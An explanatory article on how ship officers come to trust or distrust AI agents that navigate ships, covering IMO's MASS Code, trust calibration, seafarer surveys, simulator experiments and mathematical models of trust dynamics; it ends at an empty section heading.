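# Trust between people and AI agents that operate ships, and the limits of the agents' competence

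## What does an AI agent do on a ship, and what does it mean to trust it?

A shipboard AI agent is software that performs or supervises control actions on a ship. It may plan the route, keep a lookout, steer clear of other vessels or run the generators. Ships have had autopilots for about a century, but an ordinary autopilot only holds the heading or track that an officer gives it, while the newer software can choose one. An officer who leaves that choice to the software depends on its competence and can't always tell where that competence ends.

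Few ships sail with nobody aboard. When the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, announced new rules for such ships in May, it described their number as limited but noted a growing number of successful trials (IMO, 2026). Japan's MEGURI 2040 project, for instance, has a trial stage with four vessels and two control centres, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) writes that attention has shifted from the fully unmanned ship towards a mix of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operation. Kei is a vice-president of ABS, a classification society (a body that surveys ships and certifies them against technical rules). As long as this mix of operation lasts, people and agents share the work, and people have to decide how much of it to leave to the agents.

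### The tasks and the instruments

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* divides navigation into four tasks. A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can operate, to a varying degree, independently of human interaction. It may automate any one of the four tasks or all of them.

In voyage planning, the agent draws up a route or checks one it receives. The master, the ship's captain, should approve the plan and every change to it before the agent uses it. Lookout, which the Code covers under "situational awareness", means continuously gathering information about the ship's surroundings, analysing it and projecting what will happen next. Collision and grounding avoidance means changing course or speed in good time, within the ship's safe operating limits and without creating a new danger. In route execution, the agent keeps the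 ship within set distances of the planned track and alerts the master when conditions require the ship to leave it.

The agent does all of this largely with the instruments that officers use. Radar sends out radio pulses and uses their echoes to measure the distance and direction of anything that reflects them. It needs no cooperation from other vessels, but a small wooden or fibreglass boat returns a weak echo, and waves also return echoes. A computer can use successive echoes to calculate the closest point of approach, which is how near two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed. The time left to avoid a collision can be short. Two ships six nautical miles apart that approach each other head-on at 15 knots each will meet in twelve minutes.

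With the automatic identification system (AIS), each ship broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed by radio. This gives the agent a ship's name and heading, whereas radar gives only an echo. AIS doesn't show boats without a transmitter, and a false broadcast looks like a true one. A successor, the VHF data exchange system, adds authentication to reduce the risk of false broadcasts, and ships may carry it in place of AIS from 2028. The electronic chart plots the ship's position on a digital map of depths, coastlines and hazards. Many agents also use cameras.

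COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, sets out how the agent should respond to another ship. When two powered ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side keeps out of the way, and the other holds its course and speed. When they meet head-on, both turn to starboard. These rules are comparatively easy to program. The requirements for a safe speed, "early and substantial" action and good seamanship are harder to program because COLREG gives no general figure for any of them. IMO's Code gives a MASS no special treatment, so an agent has to satisfy the same rules as a human officer, including the vague ones.

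AI agents can also work below deck, though this gets less attention. An agent that manages power must supply essential systems with electricity both in normal running and after a failure. The ship also needs safeguards that stop software from starting a machine while somebody is repairing it. Other software only supports people's decisions. For example, the Republic of Korea told IMO's safety committee about AI that helps seafarers, remote operators and inspectors with maintenance.

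### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

IMO's Code defines an agent as a human or a computer system "responsible for performing or supervising control actions". Both a helmsman and a program that replaces him are agents. The term "control action" covers acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and carrying out the decision.

When a ferry is crossing from starboard, the control actions include detecting it, working out that it will pass 200 metres ahead, choosing to turn 20 degrees to starboard, and moving the rudder. An agent is an adviser if it detects the ferry, works out where it will pass, and displays a suggested turn. It acts under supervision if it also makes the turn while an officer watches and can stop it, and it acts alone if nobody is watching at that moment.

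A single ship can have agents in all of these positions at once, and an agent's position can change during a voyage. The Code therefore does not give the ship a single grade of autonomy. The official record that accompanies the ship's safety certificate lists, for each function and each phase of the voyage, who or what performs the function, who or what supervises it, and where each of them is. The supervisor may be software. For the system that monitors a ship's stability, the Code accepts either a human operator or an independent supervising function that can detect failures and degraded performance.

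"Autonomous" has a similarly narrow meaning. It describes processes or equipment designed and verified by their makers to "determine control action(s) without human intervention" under specified conditions. IMO's own announcement leaves out the conditions and refers simply to autonomous ships, as most people do. The conditions matter for trust because, if a ship's collision avoidance is autonomous in open water by day, we can't conclude anything from that about the same software in a harbour at night.

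The line between autonomy and ordinary automation is less clear. Under the Code's preamble, enhanced automation does not by itself make a ship a MASS. The technology has to augment or replace functions that the crew would otherwise perform. Read literally, that could include the old autopilot, which replaced a helmsman. In practice the flag state (the country where the owner registers the ship) decides, because the Code applies only where that state's maritime authority finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

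Even when an AI agent acts alone, every maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, where people can operate some or all of the ship's functions from elsewhere. If anyone is on board, the master should be too. Command can pass between several masters during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. The crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, which is demanding when they may have had little to do for hours.

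### The Code's status and timetable

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, after nearly a decade of discussion and trials, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The Code is voluntary, and governments can try it out while they prepare a binding version. It covers cargo ships that come under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, and it supplements that treaty. It does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships on non-commercial service. The committee also invited governments to apply the Code, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage.

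The Code applies to individual autonomous or remote functions even when a crew is aboard to handle the rest, according to *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by DNV, another classification society. A fully crewed container ship with one autonomous function could therefore fall under the Code.

The plan is to gather evidence during an "experience-building phase", start drafting the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's report of the May session, several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept it. DNV gives the date as 2032 "at the earliest". It adds that states may adopt the code before the experience-building phase is complete, so the rules could become law before some of the evidence has been gathered.

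The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to the invitation, IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). Its working group is due to design a reporting template, a data repository and the experience-building phase, which the group in May ran out of time to discuss. The template matters for the study of trust because reports that cover only equipment failures will contain little about how crews use equipment that works. In a paper for a working group that met in autumn 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed that the Code itself should cover human-automation interaction. That group preferred to leave the matter to the experience-building phase, and the committee agreed in May.

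### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The Code calls for software that is "reliable, trustworthy, safe and secure", but its list of definitions doesn't include trust. Much of the research uses the definition in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach a goal in a situation where the person is vulnerable and there is uncertainty. Their agent, like IMO's, can be a person or a machine.

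An officer who could check every calculation before the rudder moved would face little uncertainty and would hardly need to trust the agent. Trust matters when the system is too complex to understand fully and direct supervision is impractical. The officer is also vulnerable, with a ship, a crew and a career at stake.

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. For example, after watching the agent for a month, an officer believes it handles crossing traffic well, feels confident in it (trust), intends to leave it engaged through the next strait, and does so (reliance). Any of these steps can fail. An officer may trust the agent and still steer by hand because engaging it takes too long.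 Another may distrust it but leave it on because the workload is too heavy or the company insists.

A log that shows the agent engaged for most of a voyage measures reliance, while a questionnaire measures trust, so neither can substitute for the other.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. Their 1995 paper was the most widely cited on the subject when Lee and See wrote. *Trust Us*, a later paper on trust in AI, connects the two definitions by proposing that a person weighs trust as an attitude against the perceived risk, and that the result is trust as an intention. On that model, an officer could think equally well of an agent in the open ocean and in a narrow channel, yet hand over control only in the ocean, where a mistake is less dangerous. The attitude-based definition is more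 useful at sea because it allows the officer's trust to stay the same while the decision to hand over control changes.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the agent and does not depend on how the crew feels about the system. Lee and See equate it with capability, meaning what the automation can actually do.

### Grounds for trust, and trust that fits

People can base their trust on three kinds of information about an agent, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the agent does and has done, such as the distances at which it has passed other ships over the past six months. Process is how it works. An officer who understands that it combines radar with cameras and applies COLREG can judge whether that method suits the traffic ahead. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use matches their intent, since an agent meant for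 ocean passages may be unsuitable in a harbour.

Some of these grounds support trust in a wider range of conditions than others. A good record supports trust in conditions like those in which the agent earned it, but gives little evidence of how the agent will perform on its first night in fog. Knowledge of process applies more widely, because an officer who knows that the agent depends on cameras can foresee trouble in fog before encountering it. Purpose is the ground closest to good faith between people. An officer expects a human colleague to care about the ship as well as be skilled. Software has no such duty, so the officer has to consider the intentions of the people who made and installed it.

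Whatever its grounds, trust can fit the agent's capability or miss it. Lee and See draw this as a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, where the two match. Above the line is over-trust, which leads to misuse, or reliance on the agent beyond its competence. Below it is under-trust (they call it distrust), which leads to disuse, a failure to rely on the agent within its competence. On a ship the three might look like this:

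- Calibrated trust: an officer lets the agent steer across open water in clear weather and takes over before a fog bank that its cameras cannot penetrate.
- Over-trust: an officer does paperwork at night while an agent that often misses small unlit boats steers through a fishing fleet.
- Under-trust: an officer steers by hand for hours on an empty ocean that the agent handles reliably, and is tired by the time the traffic thickens.

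The aim is therefore calibrated trust, which for a poor agent means low trust. Trust should also vary by function, since the same agent may be excellent at holding a track and mediocre at spotting kayaks. Lee and See use "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or mode instead of the whole system, and "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An officer whose trust has poor resolution trusts an agent about as much when it performs superbly as when it performs barely adequately.

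Calibration is harder to measure than the graph makes it look. Trust is usually measured as a score on a questionnaire and capability as, for example, the share of encounters that the agent handles safely, and there is no way to convert one measure into the other. Capability is also hard to measure because it depends on where the agent's competence ends. The ship's operational envelope and the operational design domain of each system define this limit, called the competence boundary, on paper, but the actual limit at sea may differ.

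## Why do ship's officers trust or distrust these agents?

Most ship's officers trust the automation they already have but doubt that more of it will make seafaring safer. The best evidence comes from Norway, where nearly 7,000 seafarers answered a 2023 survey about automation and autonomy. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), worked on the survey with the Norwegian Maritime Authority and based much of his doctorate on the answers.

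Aalberg's slides *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* report how far seafarers agreed with statements about automation, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The 2,016 bridge officers (captains and mates) averaged 4.08 on statements such as "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems". Seafarers as a whole averaged 2.19 on statements about the future, such as whether self-driving vessels will make seafaring safer. Crews of domestic ferries, high-speed craft, small fishing vessels and work boats gave the lowest scores.

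The gap is wide, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. One comes from bridge officers and the other from all respondents. The statements they responded to also differ, with one set about reliance and the other about improvement. An officer who thought an autonomous ship was as safe as her own could reasonably disagree that it would make seafaring safer. The low score therefore shows that few seafarers expect these ships to improve safety, but it doesn't show that most consider them dangerous.

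Control explains part of the difference. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships*, Aalberg says officers trust autopilots because they can switch them on and off. Officers think of automation as taking over some of their tasks, but of autonomy as ultimately meaning a ship with nobody on board. Many respondents probably pictured an empty bridge, not the single autonomous functions that IMO's Code also covers. They might think quite differently about an agent that avoids collisions while they are on the bridge.

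### Pride in the job

Officers who are more committed to their profession tend to trust autonomy less. In *Pride and mistrust?*, Aalberg (2024) compared the 2,016 bridge officers' trust in autonomy with their professional commitment, which he measured with statements such as "I am proud to be a seafarer". After he controlled for age, experience, ship type, nationality, trust in existing automation and several other differences, trust scores were about 21 per cent lower for each extra point of commitment. The link was strongest among younger officers.

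This effect is smaller than it sounds, because average commitment was 4.67 out of 5 and an officer who scored a whole point lower would be unusual. Aalberg's statistical model also explained little of the variation in trust, so most of the difference between officers comes from things that weren't measured.

In his doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), Aalberg argues that officers' mistrust can stem from an unspoken worry that autonomous ships will make seamanship (the practical skill and judgement of the trade) less important and leave officers less freedom to use it. Younger officers may feel they have more of a career to lose.

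For *Does it do the same as we would?* (2024), Aalberg, Holen and colleagues spent nine days on three Norwegian ferry connections, observing crews on highly automated car ferries and interviewing 31 seafarers. One worried that passengers would wonder what he was doing on the bridge. Another said that sailing by hand, in calm or storm, was one of the most joyful things he did, and that he could see it disappearing.

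Aalberg's explanation is plausible, but it remains an interpretation. Another obvious explanation is fear of losing one's job. The survey didn't ask about job security, although Aalberg reports that this fear was not apparent among the ferry crews.

### What officers want settled first

About half of the bridge officers also wrote about autonomy in their own words. In a 2026 paper, Aalberg and his NTNU colleague Trond Kongsvik analysed these 1,009 answers with a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that often occur together, and identified 12 themes. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* lists the themes with comments from the officers. Aalberg's thesis sorts such worries into technology, people and organisation. The 12 themes fall roughly into these groups, though a few could go in more than one.

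| Group | Concern or need | An officer's comment, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Reliability | New technology must be virtually flawless |
| Technology | Backup systems | Several systems should do the same job and check one another |
| Technology | Ability to cope with different conditions | In waves above four metres, an autonomous ship may not take the bad-weather route |
| Technology | User-friendly systems and training | Systems should be easy to use, repair and operate by hand |
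| People | Human control in general | Automation can fail, so people must supervise it |
| People | Manual override | Today's systems have too many unreliable sensors to run unsupervised |
| People | Continued human presence | A matrix can't replace people when something wholly unforeseen happens |
| People | Competence and awareness | Crews become less alert because they expect an alarm for everything |
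| Organisation | Other important tasks | Who will maintain the equipment and evacuate the passengers? |
| Organisation | Emergencies | How will the ship handle a total power failure? |
| Organisation | Enough crew | Automation should not be an excuse to cut safety staffing |
| Organisation | Controlled introduction | People should stay aboard during a long trial period |

Much of officers' trust or distrust has little to do with how well an agent navigates. Even a perfect collision-avoidance system would not settle who evacuates the passengers. Improving only the agent may therefore not make officers trust autonomous ships more. Aalberg was surprised by how many officers worried most about themselves, particularly about losing their skills.

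The worries about organisation have a basis in how shipping companies introduce simpler tools. Pareliussen, Giskeødegård and Wahl (2026), in *The significance of trust in maintaining safety during digital transformations*, held 16 focus groups with managers and senior officers at Norwegian shipping companies. Although they chose companies known for their attention to digital tools, many crew members complained of poor training. One came back from holiday to a new tool that nobody aboard could teach him to use. These tools mostly collect and share data, so a badly introduced agent that steers the ship would be more serious.

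The 1,009 officers chose to comment, so they may hold stronger views than those who did not. They also wrote in 2023, when hardly any of them could have worked with an autonomous ship.

### Advice from an assistant that is always right

Seafarers are less wary when the agent only advises. To test this, Jirak and colleagues at the University of Antwerp and the Antwerp Maritime Academy surveyed the academy's students and alumni online between December 2025 and April 2026 (*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, 2026). Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch.

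Respondents imagined they were the master of a ship whose watch officer had called them late to an unclear close encounter. They looked at still images of the electronic chart and AIS, and wrote down what concerned them and what they would do. They saw the assistant's recommendation only afterwards, with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. *From Sea to System* (2025), a paper on the survey's design, had already set out this order, which keeps the advice from shaping the first answer. One scenario was a simple encounter with a clear rule to follow. The other had four additional vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

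After each scenario, respondents rated their trust on a five-point scale. They tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive, suspicious or otherwise bad (median 2), but were neutral about statements expressing trust (median 3). Trust did not differ significantly between the simple scenario and the crowded one.

Neither age nor sea experience had a clear effect. The closest result was a difference between age groups in the crowded scenario (p = 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). With only 66 people across five age groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size. Jirak and colleagues accept that their data allow no firm conclusion about either factor. Still, the results don't support the stereotype of the old captain who hates new technology, and neither does the Norwegian finding about proud young officers.

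The answers to the questions about the assistant's explanations were less consistent with each other than the answers to the questions about trust. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and equals 1 when it is perfect, was above 0.9 for the trust questions but only 0.63 and 0.61 for the explanation questions in the two scenarios. Further analysis suggested that the explanation questions measured three separate things. An officer can find a recommendation easy to understand and still not want to follow it, so a single score for "explanation quality" would mean little here.

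On that scale, respondents mostly disagreed that they had changed what they intended to do after seeing the assistant (a median of 2). This is weak evidence of distrust, because most had little reason to change. Their own decisions generally matched the correct ones, and the researchers had designed the assistant's decisions to match them too.

The researchers prepared the assistant's output in advance instead of using a working agent, and they never made it wrong, so the survey can't show whether these seafarers would notice a mistake. The researchers also called the system a "maritime assistant", partly to avoid a negative reaction, and the trust scores might have been lower under another name.

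The Antwerp scores are more favorable than the Norwegian ones, but the two surveys don't contradict each other. The Antwerp assistant left every decision to the master. The Antwerp respondents also described drawbacks much like those the Norwegians raised: failed sensors, GPS jamming, encounters that develop one after another, and junior officers who stop thinking for themselves.

### When nobody can look out of the window

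People who already operate uncrewed vessels have more specific complaints. Lynch (2025) interviewed seven such operators and four experts on the technology for a University of Southampton doctoral thesis, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*. She asked them to imagine an uncrewed vessel surveying a coastal area under the supervision of a remote centre and say what would make them trust or distrust it, and many answered from experience.

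Lynch sorted their remarks by subject and by whether they were positive or negative about trust. About half concerned what she calls the "world", which includes displays, equipment and technical faults, and 47 per cent of these were negative. Remarks about knowledge and past experience were much rarer, but 49 per cent of them were positive. The counts are rough because two coders at first agreed on only 66 per cent of a sample of passages, and because one talkative person among eleven interviewees can shift the totals.

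One operator lost much of their trust in a vessel after it had thruster and communication faults at random intervals that nobody could explain. Another stopped believing the rest of the navigation data after the AIS failed. Some vessels hit navigational buoys after losing contact with their operators. On an ordinary ship, an officer who sees a worrying engine temperature can phone the engineer, who may find that only the sensor has broken. A remote operator can often only check a reading against other readings. One participant had been just as wary on ordinary ships, and had never relied on a system there without first checking it mentally.

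From the interviews Lynch derived 41 principles for design and training, 23 of which apply specifically to trust. They cover four areas:

- **Expectations:** operators should know what each system can and can't do, and judge its information accordingly.
- **Supervision:** they should see the vessel perform all its tasks in realistic operations, receive information in something close to real time, and know what to do when the link fails.
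- **Digital information:** they should have several sources to compare, perhaps including a drone that gives them another view of the vessel.
- **Faults:** they should know which faults can occur and how serious each one is. After a failure, they need an explanation and time to rebuild trust, for instance through small trials.

Lynch regards these principles as a starting point that still needs validation in real or realistic operations.

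### Ignorance or sound judgement?

Officers' distrust may come partly from ignorance, which experience would cure. Aalberg warns that officers' views may rest on rumour and vague impressions, since so few autonomous ships exist. Lynch cites a 2019 study in which Royal Navy operators left automated systems unused because they didn't understand the systems' full capabilities.

The best evidence comes from car ferries with an "auto-crossing" system, which follows a fixed route and adjusts course and speed to stay on it. Aalberg and colleagues found that officers were sceptical at first and came to trust the system by using it. They kept comparing it with their own idea of good seamanship, and trusted it when it sailed as they would have.

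Experience had changed these crews' minds about the system they used, but not about autonomous ships. According to Norwegian SciTech News, all of those interviewed were concerned that further automation would compromise safety. Their concern seems reasonable. Auto-crossing neither warns of a collision nor steers to avoid one, so a good record on a fixed route is weak evidence about an agent that has to decide when to give way.

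With experience, some of the ferry officers came to rely on the system too much, so a rise in trust doesn't show that people understand an agent better.

Officers may instead be making a sound judgement about unproven systems. Many of their objections are specific enough to check. Some ferry captains told Aalberg that they give way to large cruise ships even where COLREG requires the ferry to hold its course, because the cruise ship's crew expects it and a ferry turns more easily. An agent that followed the written rule in those waters could create a danger that local captains know how to avoid. Seafarers also trust some functions more than others, as people with well-calibrated trust should. Some of Lynch's interviewees trusted track-following software and electronic charts, while participants were sceptical of automatic collision avoidance.

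Sound judgement doesn't fully explain officers' trust or distrust, though. Their pride also makes a difference, which would be odd if they were only assessing machines. The proudest officers may understand best what the job involves, or they may be defending their status, and the survey results don't show which. The demand for "virtually flawless" technology is also stricter than any standard that human crews meet. And an officer who judges an agent by whether it does what he would have done may reject one that operates safely but differently.

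On balance, officers' judgement explains more of what they wrote than ignorance does, though ignorance mainly explains why their picture of an autonomous ship is so vague. These surveys cannot show whether the distrust is excessive, because that would require comparing it with the competence of a particular agent, and the Norwegian questions were not about any particular agent.

An attitude survey also can't show what officers would do on the bridge. Lynch cites a 2024 study of navigation students. Most of the students trusted their systems only slightly, yet they took eight minutes on average to stop trusting a faulty one. Aalberg reports behavior among the ferry crews that a questionnaire about trust would probably have missed. Their auto-crossing system sounds an alarm near the dock, and if nobody takes over, it stops the ferry and holds it in place. The written procedure told the navigator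 to take control at any alarm, but in fog some crews deliberately ignored the alarm and used the emergency stop to give themselves time to look around before docking.

A better test would give officers an agent that makes a mistake. Researchers plan to do this in a bridge simulator, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research project database. Participants will navigate by hand and then supervise an autonomous passage that includes one deliberately flawed decision. The researchers will compare maritime officers with technically trained people who have never worked at sea. If the officers' distrust reflects expertise, they should be better at catching the flaw.

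## How does trust change as people watch an agent work?

People watching an autonomous ship trust it a little less when it starts manoeuvring to avoid another vessel, and regain some of that trust afterwards. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in an experiment with 26 seafarers. Such experiments are rare. The same team reviewed 105 studies for *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (2024) and found a noticeable gap in research on trust.

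### Four ways to avoid a container ship

Captains, mates and pilots all watched the same encounter. A 225-metre bulk carrier was heading east at 10.5 knots when a container ship approached from its starboard side at 12 knots, so COLREG required the bulk carrier to keep out of the way. The researchers told participants that the bulk carrier was autonomous, but a hidden, experienced operator steered it by following a script. The results therefore concern behaviour that people believed came from an agent. The paper describes the setting both as a ship simulator and as videos in an online questionnaire, which leaves some doubt about how realistic it felt.

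The bulk carrier avoided the container ship in four different ways:

- It turned to starboard at the usual time, in line with COLREG.
- It turned to port at the usual time, contrary to COLREG.
- It turned to starboard earlier than navigators normally would.
- It turned to starboard at the last feasible moment.

None of the runs ended in a collision. Participants first watched the two runs with standard timing, then watched the runs with early and late turns in a second phase. The researchers varied the order within each phase.

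After each run, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the ship at five stages: at the start, during ordinary sailing, while it decided how to avoid the collision, while it carried out the manoeuvre, and at the end. They already knew that the ship had got away safely when they rated how much they had trusted it at the start.

Trust rose very slightly during ordinary sailing. It was significantly lower in the decision and manoeuvre stages than in the two stages before them, and it partly recovered at the end. The drop was small, although Song and colleagues call it sharp. The average ratings for the five stages all lay between 3.62 and 3.94 on a seven-point scale, and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5.

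### What affected the ratings

The researchers analysed the ratings with a linear mixed model, which separates effects common to everyone from each person's tendency to give high or low scores. They report significance tests and graphs but no table of effect sizes. A larger F in the table below means a factor explains more of the variation relative to the variation left unexplained.

| Effect on trust | F | p |
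|---|---|---|
| Which of the four manoeuvres the ship made | 5.12 | 0.002 |
| Stage of the encounter | 2.84 | 0.024 |
| Type of vessel the observer knew | 2.74 | 0.099 |
| Experience | 1.56 | 0.245 |
| Age | 0.65 | 0.535 |
| Rank | 0.42 | 0.826 |
| Stage combined with age | 5.72 | below 0.001 |
| Stage combined with experience | 2.10 | 0.034 |
| Stage combined with vessel type | 2.08 | 0.037 |
| Stage combined with manoeuvre | 0.73 | 0.725 |
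| Stage combined with rank | 0.65 | 0.872 |

The clearest result was that observers trusted the ship more when it followed the rules and turned to starboard at the usual time than when it turned to port (p < 0.001). Both turns avoided the collision, so observers were judging how the ship avoided the other vessel as well as whether it did.

The evidence on timing is weaker. Song and colleagues conclude that an agent should turn neither too soon nor too late, because their graph shows lower trust for the early and last-minute turns than for the standard one. But they report that neither difference was significant. Participants also saw the early and last-minute runs after the standard ones, so tiredness or familiarity could have affected the scores. The experiment doesn't establish how much a last-minute turn lowers trust, though an officer would have good reason to dislike one.

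Trust changed across the stages in much the same way whether the ship followed the rules or broke them, with no detectable interaction between stage and manoeuvre (p = 0.725). With 26 people, the test could have missed a real difference, but the result suggests that observers become warier whenever an agent begins to act, even if it acts correctly. That seems reasonable, because a mistake matters most at that moment. A dip in an officer's trust therefore isn't a reliable sign that the agent has done something wrong.

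The factors in the model explained 33.8 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the differences between individuals brought this to 77.1 per cent, so trust depended more on who was watching than on what the ship did. The study provides little evidence about which people trust more. Observers under 30 showed the steepest declines, for example, but none was younger than 29. Trust also fell notably during the manoeuvre among participants from special-purpose ships, but there were only three of them.

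### Competence, safety and a chain of trust

Participants also answered five questions about each run as a whole, again on a seven-point scale:

- Dependability: how far could they count on the ship to avoid collisions in this scenario?
- Predictability: how predictable was its behaviour, given standard maritime practice?
- Anthropomorphism: how closely did it behave like a well-trained human operator?
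- Faith: how far did they believe it could cope with all collision situations?
- Safety: how unsafe did they feel during the whole process?

A factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways, combined the first four into one factor, which Song and colleagues named "system competence". The safety question formed its own factor, "situational safety". Competence accounted for 67.6 per cent of the variation in the answers and safety for 20.6 per cent. Competence correlated moderately with trust at every stage (0.51 to 0.64), whereas safety correlated with trust only at the start.

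An officer could well regard an agent as competent and still feel unsafe when it passes close to another ship. But the split may partly come from the questionnaire. The safety question asked how *unsafe* people felt, while the other four asked about something good, and questions worded in the opposite direction often form a separate factor. The researchers suggest another explanation, that participants took safety for granted in a controlled experiment. Either way, the result is weak evidence that feeling safe matters little to trust at sea.

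The team then built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and a table of probabilities describes each connection. Trust at each of the five stages after the first depends directly on trust at the stage before. Age, experience and vessel type influence trust at the first stage, the direction and timing of the turn influence it at the third, and the competence and safety factors influence it at the last. The network sorts trust into low (1–2), medium (3–5) and high (6–7).

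According to the network, an observer who sees a port turn at the usual time has a 33 per cent chance of low trust during the manoeuvre and 27 per cent at the end. The chance of high trust during the manoeuvre is greatest, at 28 per cent, when the ship turns to starboard at the usual time. Medium trust is most likely in every case. A high competence rating raises the chance of high trust at the end more than any other factor, which is unsurprising because participants gave both ratings in the same questionnaire.

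These percentages are rough. Final trust depends on three other variables with three levels each, which makes 27 combinations. If all 26 people rated all four runs, the researchers had 104 sets of answers, or about four per combination. Another limitation is that, in the chain, an early impression can affect a much later stage only through the stages in between.

A more basic limitation is that participants only watched. They couldn't stop the turn, take the helm or call the master, and they had no ship at risk, so they lacked the vulnerability that is part of Lee and See's definition of trust. A supervising officer might trust the same agent more, because she can intervene, or less, because she is responsible for what it does. The ratings also don't show when participants would have taken over, since someone who scored the port turn at 2 might still have let it continue and someone who scored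 it at 5 might have intervened.

### Updating trust after each encounter

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a simple way to calculate how trust changes over many encounters. They represent trust with a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two positive numbers, a and b, determine its shape. Its average is the predicted level of trust:

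trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The amounts differ from person to person, and for most people a failure adds more than a success. Suppose an officer starts with a and b both at 2, a good encounter adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 8 to b. These numbers are only an illustration:

| What has happened | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
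| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 20 good encounters | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Then one failure | 22 | 10 | 0.69 |

This officer would need another 88 good encounters to return to 0.92. Trust also shifts less easily as experience accumulates. If the same failure came after 200 good encounters instead of 20, it would lower trust only from 0.99 to 0.95. This slower change is sensible if the agent stays the same, but dangerous if a software update has made it worse.

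Over a very long period, trust settles at a level that depends on the agent's reliability r (the share of encounters it handles successfully) and on the weights s and f that the person gives to a success and a failure:

long-run trust = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

With the weights above, an agent that handles 95 per cent of encounters well ends up with a trust level of 0.70. Trust would match the success rate only if the officer weighted successes and failures equally. Lower trust may be reasonable, since the harm from one collision can outweigh the benefit of many safe passages.

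Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' automatic threat detector was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, which the researchers had adapted to use the same information. For each person, the model used that person's reports from the first ten trials, one report in every ten after that, and the data from the other 38 people. An officer supervising a ship would therefore have to report her trust from time to time for the model to work this well.

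Most participants, whom Guo and Yang call "Bayesian decision makers", behaved roughly as the model predicts, but others did not. The trust of "oscillators" swung widely. "Disbelievers" had low trust throughout, and four people almost always reported very little trust. An agent's good record may do nothing to persuade a disbeliever.

### What the calculation leaves out

The model counts each encounter as a success or a failure, but a ship's behaviour is rarely that simple. It would count all four runs in the bulk carrier experiment as successes because none ended in a collision, yet the observers trusted the port turn less. A model for ships would need at least to distinguish a good manoeuvre from one that avoided a collision by luck.

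*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports on 75 people who did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid. Failures changed their trust more than successes did, as the Beta model allows. But participants also showed outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turns out, and a contrast effect, which means judging something partly by comparison with something else. The Beta model includes neither. An officer with a strong outcome bias might trust an agent more after it turned far too late but narrowly missed a fishing boat.

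The model also assumes that the agent's ability stays constant and that its performance is known immediately, as Guo and Yang acknowledge. It leaves out the conditions of each encounter, so twenty good encounters in clear weather raise the officer's predicted trust by the same amount whether the next one is in clear weather or fog.

The order of events makes no lasting difference either. A failure in the first encounter would lower the officer's trust from 0.50 to 0.17, but 20 good encounters would then raise it to 0.69, the same level as if the failure had come last. A real officer might have switched the agent off after the failure and never seen the good encounters. A company that installs an agent before it works properly and plans to improve it later runs the same risk, because the crew may stop using it before it improves.

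Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues (2025) object in *Trust in Automation (TiA)* that much earlier research treats trust as static and one-directional. They present a simulation model of trust and empirical findings on the supervisory control of autonomous ships. A simulation can represent feedback that the Beta model leaves out. For instance, trust might lead an officer to rely more on the agent, and that reliance would then determine how much of the agent's work the officer sees.

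Poornikoo's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Perspective on Human-Automation Interaction (HAI)* (2024), uses simulation because safety, cost and practicality make it hard to study how people interact with automation on real ships, particularly when one remote operator supervises several vessels. But a simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions, so researchers still have to check its results against what people actually do.

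### Meeting an unmanned ship

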